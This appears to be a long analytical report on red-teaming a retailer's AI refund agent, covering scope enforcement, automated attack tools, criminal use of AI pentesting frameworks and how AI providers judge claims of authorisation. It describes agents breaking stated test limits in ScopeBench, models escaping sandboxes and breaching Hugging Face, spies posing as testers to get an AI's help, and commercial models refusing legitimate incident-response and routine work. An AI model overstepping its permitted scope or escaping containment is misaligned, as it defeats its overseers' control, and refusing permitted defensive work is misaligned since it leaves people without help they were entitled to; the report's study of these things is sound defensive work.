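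Known systems are often simulations, which limits what a test can show. Microsoft admits that the invented data in its testing service doesn't represent real data, and that its mock tools can supply invented data but can't imitate behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which assesses the open-source tool behind that service, also uses simulated roles and permissions. If a model stays within its role in such a test, the tester still doesn't know whether the real refund function would have blocked a forbidden call. The retailer's own precautions add to the problem, because a shop whose 500 customers all use example.com doesn't look real, and a model that detects this may behave differently.

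Developers can improve the copy. Microsoft recommends a "purple environment", which isn't in production but has production-like resources. Developers can also strengthen the copy's containment. Microsoft limits how aggressive its service's attacks are because it can't yet lock the sandbox down completely, so a retailer with a more secure copy could run harsher attacks.

Still, knowing exactly which system you tested is of little use if your customers use a different one. European financial regulators seem to agree, since DORA requires its advanced penetration tests to run on live production systems. The European Central Bank (2025) likewise describes tests under its own framework, TIBER-EU, as controlled red-team tests of critical live systems. These tests still have limits, but they don't use a simulation. The sensible plan for the retailer is to run thousands of attacks in staging, then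 a few on the live agent under tighter rules.

### Written down, told to the testing agent, or enforced

Agreeing on a limit doesn't by itself prevent a test from crossing it. The retailer can exclude the courier's real agent in the rules of engagement, which bind the people who signed them and help to settle later who was at fault. If an AI agent runs the attacks, the tester can also put the exclusion in that agent's prompt. Or the engineers can give the staging copy no connection to the courier and no password for its message channel, so any attempt to reach the courier should fail, whatever the tester or the agent does.

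It is easy to tell an agent what it may test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reproduces a prompt for an agent that tested a university's computer science network. The prompt lists the permitted address ranges, limits use of the agent's login to those ranges and forbids it to "access or test any address outside the defined scope".

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how well instructions like these work, using 30 hacking tasks in which an agent could reach its goal only by breaking the stated limits. In one task, the agent had an ordinary user's login to a help desk and had to find out whether it could read a restricted ticket. Asking for the ticket directly failed. An internal function would let the agent assign the ticket to itself and then read it, but the instructions told it not to change a ticket's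 owner.

Eight models made 1,440 attempts under such limits, and the researchers counted violations in 558 of them, or 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within the limits in only 34% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, which did better than Sonnet when the tasks had no limits, stayed within them in 70%. The model with the highest rate, 87%, could complete only 12% of the tasks even without limits, so it may have complied partly because it was not very capable.

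These figures probably overstate the problem. A language model identified many of the violations, and a human expert who checked 50 of them disagreed with 14. The tasks also made violations unusually tempting because they offered no permitted way to succeed, and newer models have since come out. But a test of the refund agent could create a similar temptation. If every attack on the staging copy fails and the testing agent comes across the live mailbox's address, using it, though forbidden, may be the only option left that looks promising.

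Caldwell and colleagues gave some agents a full brief with a rules-of-engagement section and others a casual message with the same limits, and found no consistent difference in violations overall. They also found 46 attempts in which an agent obtained the answer by a forbidden route but never submitted it. In such cases, agents often recognised that they had gone too far and spent their remaining turns looking for a permitted route. A client who read only the final answer would see an ordinary failure, so somebody has to read the logs to find the violation.

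dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, argues that the software around the model should enforce the scope. The proposed design uses a signed digital permit that lists targets and actions and has an expiry time. Before each action, the software checks the signature, the time, and whether the target and the action fall within the permit. Nothing the agent does during the test can widen it. The software also logs every action, and computes a digital fingerprint for each entry from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone alters or removes an entry, the later fingerprints no longer match.

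Parts of this worked when dos Santos tried them on NeuroSploit, a testing tool dos Santos developed. The tool rejected altered permits and dropped an unauthorised computer from the list of permitted targets. But when a test's main target was outside the permit, the tool surveyed it anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed. A retailer that buys such a tool should first try it on a target it ought to reject. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every fingerprint, so an outside party would need to hold copies of some fingerprints to detect the change. NeuroSploit doesn't yet arrange this.

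Who controls the enforcement also matters. NeuroSploit uses the same secret key to sign permits and to check them, so a tester who holds the key could write their own permit. Dos Santos recommends that the client keep a separate signing key. Similarly, Happe and colleagues observe that asking a human to approve each action can prevent accidents, but a malicious operator will approve the attack.

Software can enforce a limit only if somebody has stated it precisely. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives a sample engagement letter that permits up to 10,000 web requests, of two read-only types, to any subdomain of example.com. But a program has to look up a site's address and open a connection before it can request a page, and a monitor that treats those steps as separate actions would block them unless the rules allowed them. The retailer's help pages might also have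 an address that fits the permitted pattern but run on another company's servers. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to check that the client is responsible for the public addresses on its list. The formal version of the letter has no separate rule for time, so somebody would have to enforce the test's dates another way.

When it is unclear whether a newly discovered system is in scope, *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes using a separate model to estimate the probability that it is. Uncertain estimates, such as 0.55, go to a human. The separate model always gives the same answer to the same question, which is an improvement on a language model whose interpretation of the rules might vary, but that answer can still be wrong.

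Engineers could enforce most of the retailer's sample rules without anything so elaborate. They could leave out the connections to excluded systems, stop the test after 2,000 emails and issue a login that expires on Friday at five. The ban on seeking content that the provider trained its model to refuse is harder to enforce because it depends on what an email is meant to achieve, so the retailer has to rely on instructions and someone reading the logs.

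Even well-enforced limits may later fail. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken out of sandboxes during their developers' own tests. Happe and colleagues imagine a testing tool whose safeguards work until its user switches to a more capable model, which bypasses them even though the tool itself hasn't changed. The retailer should recheck its barriers whenever it changes the model that runs the attacks.

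## How an automated attack runs, and why one tool serves both purposes

The retailer's sample rules allow up to 2,000 hostile emails, far more than one tester could write by hand in a week. Automated red-teaming tools can write, send and score them. PyRIT from Microsoft, garak from NVIDIA, and Promptfoo are free to download. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI but remains open source, so anyone can read, copy and change its code.

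### One run against the staging copy

To start a run, the tester connects the tool to the target. Following Promptfoo's *Getting started*, they would enter the staging copy's web address, its request format and a description of its purpose. They might describe the user as a customer who mustn't receive more than the price of an order or see anyone else's address. The description is optional, but it improves both the attacks and the scoring.

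The connection can also be indirect. According to Microsoft, PyRIT can send text to something other than a language model, such as a storage account that the agent will read later. A tester could use this to plant an injection in an imitation of the courier's tracking notes.

Next, the tester picks the attack's goals, such as getting an excessive refund. Promptfoo scans for more than 50 types of vulnerability. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* reports more than 190 "probes", each of which sends prompts designed to expose a particular weakness.

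Some of garak's probes use fixed prompts. In Promptfoo, and in PyRIT's longer attacks, a language model separate from the one inside the refund agent writes messages tailored to the target. Promptfoo uses "specialized uncensored models", presumably because ordinary ones might refuse to write the attacks. The tool may then translate, paraphrase or encode each message, since a defence that detects the original wording may miss the new version.

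The tool sends the message, collects the reply and passes it to a scorer, which decides whether the attack worked. The scorer can be a simple program or another language model. Microsoft's *Attack*, part of PyRIT's documentation, describes a longer attack in which the attacking model writes another message after each failure, until the attack succeeds or reaches a maximum number of turns. If the refund agent asks for a photograph of the broken kettle, the attacking model can change its story in response. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a similar loop, in which each new attempt draws on the earlier failures.

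Finally, the tool produces a report. PyRIT records the objective, the outcome and the reason for it, the number of turns and the last reply. garak gives a failure rate for each probe and keeps a separate log of the attempts that worked. Promptfoo sorts its findings by type and severity and suggests repairs. The tools have different names for similar parts:

| Step | PyRIT | garak | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
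| Connect to the system under attack | Target | Generator | Target |
| Choose what to attempt | Objective | Probe | Plugin |
| Rewrite the message | Converter | Buff | Strategy |
| Judge the reply | Scorer | Detector | Evaluation engine |
| Keep a record | Memory | Report and hit log | Report |

### Mistakes by the scorer

The scorer is probably the weakest part of the loop. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a podcast interview with one of the tool's maintainers, warns that an automatic judge with 80% accuracy can create false confidence. Suppose 12 of 500 attempts on the refund agent worked. A judge that is wrong a fifth of the time on both successes and failures will flag about 10 of the 12 successes and about 98 of the 488 failures. The report will show a success rate of about 21%, when the true rate is 2.4%, and most of the "successes" that engineers investigate will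 be failed attempts.

The maintainer suggests combining several scorers and having a person check ambiguous cases. For refunds, a simpler remedy is for the scorer to ignore what the agent wrote and check the record of every payment kept by the program that imitates the payment company. This also catches an agent that pays a refund and then refuses it in its closing message.

### The target is a setting

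Promptfoo keeps the target's address in a configuration file, one of Microsoft's examples for PyRIT stores it in a single variable, and garak identifies the target through two command-line options. If the retailer's tester replaced the staging copy's address with the rival's, the tool would attack the rival. Promptfoo's scanner runs on the user's own computer and "can attack any endpoint accessible from your machine or network".

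The tester might have to adjust a few other settings, because the rival's agent may expect a different format or require a login. But an agent that serves the public has to accept messages from the public. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the tool can operate a web browser, so it could type into the rival's chat window as a customer would. This feature is also useful to honest testers. The PyRIT maintainer recommends testing through the interface that customers use, because a test that bypasses it may reach the wrong version of the model or miss faults in the surrounding code.

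The scorer is harder to reuse against someone else's agent, because an outsider can't read the owner's payment records and has to rely on the agent's reply or wait to see whether any money arrives. This makes the results less reliable but doesn't make the attack less harmful.

### What 12 successes in 500 attempts mean

Suppose the tester makes 500 attempts on the staging copy, and the copy's payment record shows 12 forbidden refunds. The attack success rate is 12/500, or 2.4%. If each attempt independently has that chance of success, a fraudster who makes 50 attempts has about a 70% chance of getting at least one forbidden refund, since 1 − (1 − 0.024)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70.

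Twelve successes give only a rough estimate of the rate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 4.1%, so the fraudster's chance could be between about 50% and 88%. NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* shows that garak can calculate such intervals by repeatedly resampling its own results.

The attempts may not be independent, either. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. Suppose the 500 attempts consist of 100 different emails, each sent five times, and three of the emails account for all 12 successes, four each. A fraudster who picks ten of the 100 emails at random and sends each five times has only about a 27% chance of success, because most sets of ten include none of the three. But a fraudster who already has one of the three will succeed about four times in five each time they send it. Engineers therefore need to know both the overall rate and which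 emails worked.

The rate also depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. If each message has an independent 2.4% chance of success and the tool allows ten messages per conversation, about 22% of conversations will include a successful attack. A company that wants to look secure could report the lower rate by counting messages, while a vendor of security products could report the higher one by counting conversations.

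If none of the 500 attempts works, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.6%, the value of p at which (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05. At that rate, a fraudster who sent another 500 emails would have a 95% chance of getting at least one refund.

In staging, the 12 successes are fake refunds that the tester can erase, but on the rival's live agent they would be real refunds of £400 each, or £4,800 in total. A more precise estimate of the success rate would do more damage, because precision depends mainly on the number of successes. The standard error, as a share of the rate, is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, or about 29% with 12 successes. Reducing it to 10% would take about 100 successes, which would cost the rival £40,000 in refunds.

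An outsider who only wants to show that the flaw exists can stop at the first success, which would take about 42 attempts on average. The rival would then lose £400, or nothing if the outsider returns the money. The harm from successful attacks is a strong reason to measure success rates only on systems where successes are harmless, but a weaker objection to looking for a single flaw. Even one success can do harm that can't be undone, such as leaking a customer's address. The outsider also has to set up the tool to stop early, since a standard Promptfoo scan prepares several hundred hostile inputs across many kinds of harm.

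### Testing tools in criminal use

Criminals used penetration-testing software long before it contained AI. The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that testers use to imitate an intruder already inside a network. Its maker, Fortra, screens buyers, but criminals obtained pirated copies. In 2023, Fortra and Microsoft got a US court order to disrupt the servers running those copies.

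HexStrike AI, released in 2025, connects language models to more than 150 security tools. According to The Hacker News (2025), its website presents it as a way to speed up authorised red-teaming, capture-the-flag exercises and bug bounty hunting. The security company Check Point soon warned that criminals were using it against newly discovered flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic. The published evidence was thin, and iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes it as screenshots of alleged criminals discussing the tool. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* provided stronger evidence, reporting that a suspected China-linked group had used HexStrike and a similar tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

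CyberStrikeAI's developer calls it an "AI-native security testing platform", according to *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* by the security company Team Cymru. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker used it in a campaign against FortiGate firewalls in early 2026. Team Cymru saw 21 internet addresses running the tool between 20 January and 26 February. One had communicated with breached firewalls, according to SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks*. The other 20 could have belonged to criminals, testers or students.

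The most serious case so far is ARTEX. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, a developer who uses the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for security teams to use on systems they own or have permission to assess. The user gives ARTEX a target and an objective. Its agents divide the work, run existing security tools and try to exploit any weaknesses they find.

The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and that in some intrusions they gained privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese espionage group targeted more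 than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. South Korean police also arrested seven people over about 8.2 million records stolen mostly with ARTEX.

Accounts of the largest attack, on customers of the software company ConnectWise, differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. iAfrica reports that the attackers tried to get into that many, and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised.

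Attackers' tools make scoring mistakes too. Check Point found the databases of ten ARTEX installations exposed on the internet and read the records. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that in one cryptocurrency campaign, 292 objectives led to 400,791 agent messages, almost 1,400 per objective, without further prompting from the operator. The campaign earned nothing, and the agents had sometimes mistaken a successful server reply for a successful theft.

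ARTEX, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI break into computers and networks, whereas PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo send hostile text to AI applications. The cases are therefore only indirect evidence of how criminals might use a tool like Promptfoo. But they show that describing a tool as being for authorised testing does little to stop someone from using it on another target.

### Evidence of a tester's purpose

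We can learn little about a testing tool's user from its presence alone. The scanning company Censys found 1,465 computers with ARTEX consoles open to the internet. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* calls these "malicious instances", but Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher who did the work, said some may belong to authorised testers, as UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* reports.

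Looking for other suspicious software on the same computers helps only a little. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that 155 of the computers, or 10.6%, also ran software that Censys classes as a threat. That category includes Cobalt Strike, which authorised testers use, and a scanner by ARTEX's developer.

The exposed databases are much better evidence because they contain the operators' instructions. One operator told the agents to obtain certificates for signing iPhone apps, and the certificates' passwords, from ten online services. The agents took more than 300 certificates and checked whether they could use them. A tester might check one certificate to prove a flaw is real but would not need 300.

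If the rival finds hostile emails in its refund agent's mailbox, it won't have the sender's instructions. It would have to consider other evidence:

| Evidence | What would suggest an authorised test | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A test account that the rival issued | Thieves steal logins |
| Knowledge of the design | Attacks that fit the agent's actual tools and policy | Former employees know these, and some hired testers start without them |
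| Volume | A number of attempts that matches a written plan | A thief may need only one |
| Concealment | Messages from senders the rival was told to expect | Some authorised tests are secret from most staff |
| Treatment of data | The sender stops at the first real address and copies nothing else | The rival may be unable to check what the sender kept |
| Reporting | A prompt and complete report | An extortionist reports the flaw too |

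The number of attempts is an especially poor guide to whether the sender is a tester or a thief, because careful measurement can take hundreds of attempts, while a thief may leave after one refund. The sender's behavior after a success is more informative. Someone who keeps the money and returns the next day under a new name is unlikely to be a tester.

Evidence from before the attack also deserves more weight than evidence from after it, because anyone who gets caught can write a report afterward. A plan that the rival's head of security received the week before is hard to fake, but even such strong evidence of a good purpose doesn't give the attacker permission.

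### What tool makers can control

Licence terms are the easiest control to impose and perhaps the weakest. Promptfoo's MIT licence and garak's Apache licence let people use the software for any purpose. ARTEX's developer insisted that the tool was only for authorised tests, but that didn't stop anyone from using it without authorisation. Terms work better for a hosted service, because the operator can close an account. OpenAI could close the account of a customer who used its managed red-teaming service to test a stranger's agent, but its documentation also recommends the open-source Promptfoo, which anyone can run without becoming a customer.

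A seller can also check its buyers. This keeps out some criminals, but others may use pirated copies, as they did with Cobalt Strike, and a respectable buyer can still target a stranger's system. After the attacks, ARTEX's developer moved to a closed version for paying customers, but payment alone is a poor check because criminals can pay too.

A better control makes the connection depend on the target's owner. Palo Alto Networks' *Connection Methods*, the documentation for a commercial testing product, contains a partial example. To test an agent built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a customer has to register an application in Microsoft's identity system and get consent for its permissions. An outsider would struggle to do this for a rival's agent. But for any other web address, the customer only has to supply the address, login details and request format. If the target is private, its owner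 can add the tool's internet addresses to a list of permitted visitors, which is quite good evidence of consent, but the tool can reach a public refund agent without this step.

Tool makers could ask for proof of domain control instead, a step that Promptfoo's setup guide doesn't include. The tool would give the user a random code to publish in the records of the target's web domain, and would attack only after finding it there. The retailer could do this for its own site in a few minutes, but the tester couldn't do it for the rival's. The proof wouldn't show that the courier had agreed to receive false reports, though, and it works badly for an agent that runs on a software supplier's domain shared by hundreds of shops.

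Target allowlists, which restrict a tool to approved systems, mainly protect honest testers from mistakes. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, pointed out that ARTEX's scope is defined by configurable rules and instructions but not enforced by the software. Even when open-source software does enforce a strict allowlist, users can remove it by editing the code.

Logs have a similar limit. garak records each run in detail, but it stores the record on the user's own computer, where the user can delete it. Investigators could read the ARTEX records only because the operators had configured their servers badly. A hosted service can keep a copy that the user can't delete. By default, Promptfoo's cloud service writes the attacks, so the company could notice when a customer's target description names somebody else's shop. But users can choose another model to write the attacks,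 so a determined user might avoid this check.

The strength of all these controls depends on whether the maker still runs part of the tool. ARTEX relies on outside language models, so their providers can refuse to help. However, one operator switched to more permissive Chinese models after getting refusals from Claude Opus 5.5.

### Open release or restriction

The best argument for open release is that small organisations need to test their agents too. NVIDIA's stated aim for *garak* is to "lift the LLM security poverty line". A kettle shop that can't afford a managed service can run garak for little more than the cost of the model calls, and outside contributors can add new tests. Mohammad Osama, who developed HexStrike, told iTnews that defenders can detect intrusions and repair flaws faster with the same technology attackers use.

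Both sides can use the tools, as Osama says, but they don't benefit equally. A defender has to run the tool, understand the results and fix the flaws, while an attacker can look for a company that hasn't. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services, whose owners are among the least likely to run a security scanner. It also warned that the tool lets people with little expertise run several complex attacks at once. Many of the attacks exploited weak passwords and missing second login checks, which a free scanner could have revealed. Apparently nobody had run one or acted on the results.

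Restricting early access can give defenders a head start. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this reasoning behind the limited early release of Mythos Preview, a general-purpose Anthropic model that could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. Selected organisations got access first so that they could find and fix flaws before the capability spread. A tool maker could also restrict access, but only before publishing the tool. ARTEX's developer took down the original code on 8 October, about ten weeks after its release, but by then other people had copies, translations and modified versions. The withdrawal therefore mainly deprived honest users of an official source of updates.

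The head start is also short if equivalent tools are already available. Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the computers that ran ARTEX, and HexStrike and other AI testing tools on some of the rest. An attacker who couldn't get ARTEX could have used one of these instead, though it might have been less effective.

Open release seems the better choice for tools that send hostile text to an agent. A fraudster needs only one email that works and can write it without any software, whereas the retailer needs hundreds of tests every time it changes its agent. The case for restricting release is much stronger for a tool that can break into a network and take its data with little supervision. Its maker could publish the part that finds weaknesses and give the part that exploits them only to known security teams, but everyone else would then be unsure which weaknesses are real.

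## How AI companies judge a claim that an attack is authorised

Unlike the maker of a downloaded tool, a company that runs a language model on its own servers receives every request. If the retailer's tester asks such a model to write an email that will trick a refund agent into overpaying, the company's software can examine the request before the model answers. But it can't determine who owns the refund agent, and a fraudster could send the same request and falsely claim to own it.

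The company can therefore mistakenly help an intruder or turn away a defender. Anthropic's Claude helped a group of spies in 2025, and in July 2026 commercial models refused to help a company investigating a break-in.

### Written rules and verified access

Anthropic prohibits people from using its models to find or exploit flaws in a system without the owner's authorisation. Its exception for lawful testing covers the tester's own systems and systems whose owner has agreed. It also covers work within the scope of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, or a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organisation's published rules for reporting them. OpenAI forbids users of its security programme to compromise a system "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". So a tester with a genuine contract still breaks OpenAI's rule if they go outside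 the agreed scope.

These rules permit the retailer's test and forbid the attack on its rival, but they don't help a model tell one from the other. Providers also use automatic filters, which can block a request even when the user has permission. Anthropic acknowledges that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken its policy.

All three companies now give verified security professionals access to models with looser filters or stronger hacking skills. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had a Blue level for defence and a Red level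 for penetration testing since August, according to CyberScoop. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers and other high-priority defenders early access to advanced models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply to do attack work | Organisations only | Organisations only | Organisations, for their internal security teams |
| Checks on the applicant | Business registration, plus evidence of security work | A business identity check, then a review of eligibility | A background check on security history and ethical record |
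| Permission for a test | In-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance | The customer agrees to test only systems that it owns or has explicit permission to test | The programme allows only "authorized threat simulation" |
| Control after admission | Data retention by default, with human review of automatic flags | OpenAI can suspend access or demand more documents | The organisation must track its employees' access and use |

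The confirmation Anthropic asks for covers two conditions for valid permission, authority over the target and approval before the act. But applicants are only describing their own practice, and the published requirements don't oblige them to show permission for any particular test. The confirmation isn't among the requirements for outside testing firms, even though their business is attacking other people's systems. Such a firm can qualify with one professional credential, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, but it then needs separate approval to work for clients. An October version of Anthropic's programme page limits that work to code and systems "the customer owns or operates".

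OpenAI relies more on its contract. Its August 2026 terms require applicants to guarantee that their answers are true and to cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim. A false claim of permission could therefore be expensive for a company with assets and a known address. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

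OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that newly approved users test their access by asking for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a tool for building websites, and that they run it only on their own computer. The model may respond with a finished exploit that works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one. In the guide's example of a refusal, the model instead offers a program that checks for the flaw. OpenAI knows more about an approved customer than about an ordinary user, but no more about where they will use the exploit.

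### Spies who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent, and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

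The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive tests. An honest penetration tester would say much the same. The claim was easy to make, and Claude could not ask the targets whether they had hired anyone.

According to the full report, the operators' sustained activity eventually triggered detection. By then, they had already broken into some of their targets. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

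The case is good evidence that a false claim of permission can accompany a successful attack. It is weaker evidence of how much the claim contributed, because the operators also used other deceptions. It also can't show how often people lie about testing, because Anthropic had reason to investigate these users but no similar reason to check the stories of people whose requests looked ordinary.

### Defenders who looked like attackers

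Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had the opposite problem. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material, which contained real attack commands and exploit code, to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

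Hugging Face says the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They ran it on the company's own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified the models staff had tried first as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

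The refusal seems to have done limited damage because Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a replacement. A kettle retailer in the same position would probably have neither. Running the replacement itself also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. It now advises defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack, though it adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

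Prior approval might have avoided the problem. Anthropic now lists incident response under Defense Access and aims to decide on applications in two days. That is slow during a break-in, so a company would need to apply beforehand.

Refusals also affect people who aren't handling an emergency. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work). The software blocked the request as a violation of Anthropic's policy. An error like this wastes minutes, but it can affect far more people than a refusal during an intrusion.

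### Weighing the two mistakes

A provider that wants to balance these errors needs to know how many of the people asking are honest, and how much harm each error does. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests a month for help with attacking refund agents. Turning away an honest tester wastes £50 of the tester's time, and helping a fraudster leads to £2,000 of fraud. If 98% of the requests are honest and the provider helps everyone, 200 fraudsters steal £400,000. If it refuses everyone, 9,800 testers lose £490,000 worth of time between them. Helping everyone is slightly better, but a small change in the share of honest requests reverses the answer:

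| Share of honest requests | Cost of helping everyone | Cost of refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | £200,000 | £495,000 |
| 98% | £400,000 | £490,000 |
| 95% | £1,000,000 | £475,000 |

Let *h* be the share of requests that are honest, *R* the harm from refusing an honest request and *H* the harm from helping with a dishonest one. Helping everyone does less harm than refusing everyone when *hR* > (1 − *h*)*H*, that is, when *h* > *H*/(*H* + *R*). With *H* = 2,000 and *R* = 50, the threshold is 2,000/2,050, or about 97.6%.

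The threshold depends heavily on the kind of help requested. A dishonest user who gets a tool for breaking into a company's network might do £200,000 of damage. If refusing an honest user still costs £50, the provider should help only if fewer than about one request in 4,000 is dishonest. Refusing to explain the log of a past attack might cost a defender £5,000, while an explanation might be worth only £500 to an intruder. The provider should then help if more than about 9% of such requests are honest. If these figures are even roughly right, the models that refused to help Hugging Face were much too strict, even if most people who submit attack logs are malicious. The provider would still need to watch for users who submit an exploit "for analysis" and then ask the model to improve it.

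The different levels of access fit this reasoning, because applicants must prove more as the possible harm rises. Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. It has evidently decided that the risk of these attacks outweighs the benefit, even though a company might have a good reason to try one on its own servers.

Checking users can do better than helping or refusing everyone. If 98% of 10,000 requests are honest, a check that admits 90% of honest testers and 20% of fraudsters would turn away 980 testers, at a cost of £49,000, and let through 40 fraudsters, who would steal £80,000. The total of £129,000 is about a third of the cost of helping everyone. But 86% of the 1,140 people turned away would be honest, so a provider with a good check could still receive many justified complaints.

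The calculation must also account for what people do after a refusal. A fraudster might turn to another model, as one ARTEX operator did. If half of refused fraudsters would do the same damage anyway, helping one adds only £1,000 of harm on average, and the threshold for refund attacks drops from 97.6% to about 95.2%. Defenders can switch models too, so refusing them does less harm.

The real inputs are uncertain because a provider rarely learns whether a user told the truth. Its incentives may also distort its choice. A provider whose model helps in a famous robbery will be named in the news, whereas refusing a tester mostly harms the tester and the tester's client. I expect this to make providers refuse too often, though they do lose business when customers like Hugging Face go elsewhere.

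### What each check can establish

A stated purpose is the weakest check. If every honest tester and 95% of the fraudsters claim to have permission, a provider that believes every claim lets through 190 fraudsters, and the cost is still £380,000. The provider should still consider what people say, because an admission of bad intent is much better evidence than a claim of good intent. Anthropic refuses any request with stated malicious intent, even from approved users.

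Documents are harder to produce, especially when the provider can confirm them at their source. Anthropic asks for links to public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A smaller testing firm can submit a statement of work from the past year with the confidential parts removed, but this shows only that some client has hired the firm. Even when a letter is authentic and names the right target, the signer's authority can be in doubt, as it was in De Mercurio and Wynn's case in Iowa.

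Users have more to lose from misuse once a company has verified their identity. Anthropic asks individuals for government identification and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, which makes a stolen account harder to use. A fraudster who has submitted a passport risks being identified if the police investigate. An intelligence service is less likely to be deterred, and could apply through a real company. Rejected applicants to Anthropic's programme can try again after seven days. If each of an intruder's applications had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 67%, although a company that checks earlier applications should be able to reduce it.

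Identity checks also exclude honest people. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for the access levels that cover penetration testing, so a freelance tester with a signed contract may have to use a less suitable model. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These may be sensible reasons to refuse access, but they have little to do with whether a client agreed to a particular test.

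The retailer would also have trouble qualifying for Red Team Access. An in-house team needs evidence such as a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year, which few kettle retailers have. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. It aims to decide within two weeks, and approval for client work takes about another week, but reviews are currently running late. An unapproved firm that wanted to use Claude for the retailer's test on 11 January would need to apply almost immediately. OpenAI excludes security services for outside customers from Daybreak and refers companies to a separate partner programme.

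Proof of control over the target comes closest to showing that an attack is authorised, but none of the three programmes lists it as a requirement. Anthropic already uses a similar technique for another purpose. A customer who buys Claude through Amazon's cloud has to create a special role in its Amazon account, which proves that it administers the account. If the retailer's staging copy runs in the same account, the same step could show that the retailer controls the target. Bug bounty hunters could not pass this check, because their targets belong to someone else. For them, the provider could compare the target with the bounty programme's published scope.

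Even with proof of control, a provider may see the name of an approved system without knowing whether the attack went there, because the tester's software usually makes the connection to the target while the model supplies text and commands. The proof works better when the provider also runs the environment from which the attack starts and can block traffic to other addresses.

Monitoring after access can catch people who passed every other check. If it halved the damage done by the 40 fraudsters in the example, the total cost would fall from £129,000 to £89,000. Monitoring requires the provider to keep records of what users do, so Anthropic makes data retention a default condition of its programme. Retention is a problem for defenders whose logs contain passwords, and Anthropic lets some organisations with an existing exemption take part without it. Monitoring works best against long campaigns,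 such as that of the 2025 spies, who made thousands of requests at their peak. It is less effective against a fraudster who needs one convincing email to a refund agent and may make only one request.

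## When tests of a developer's own agent reached other people's systems

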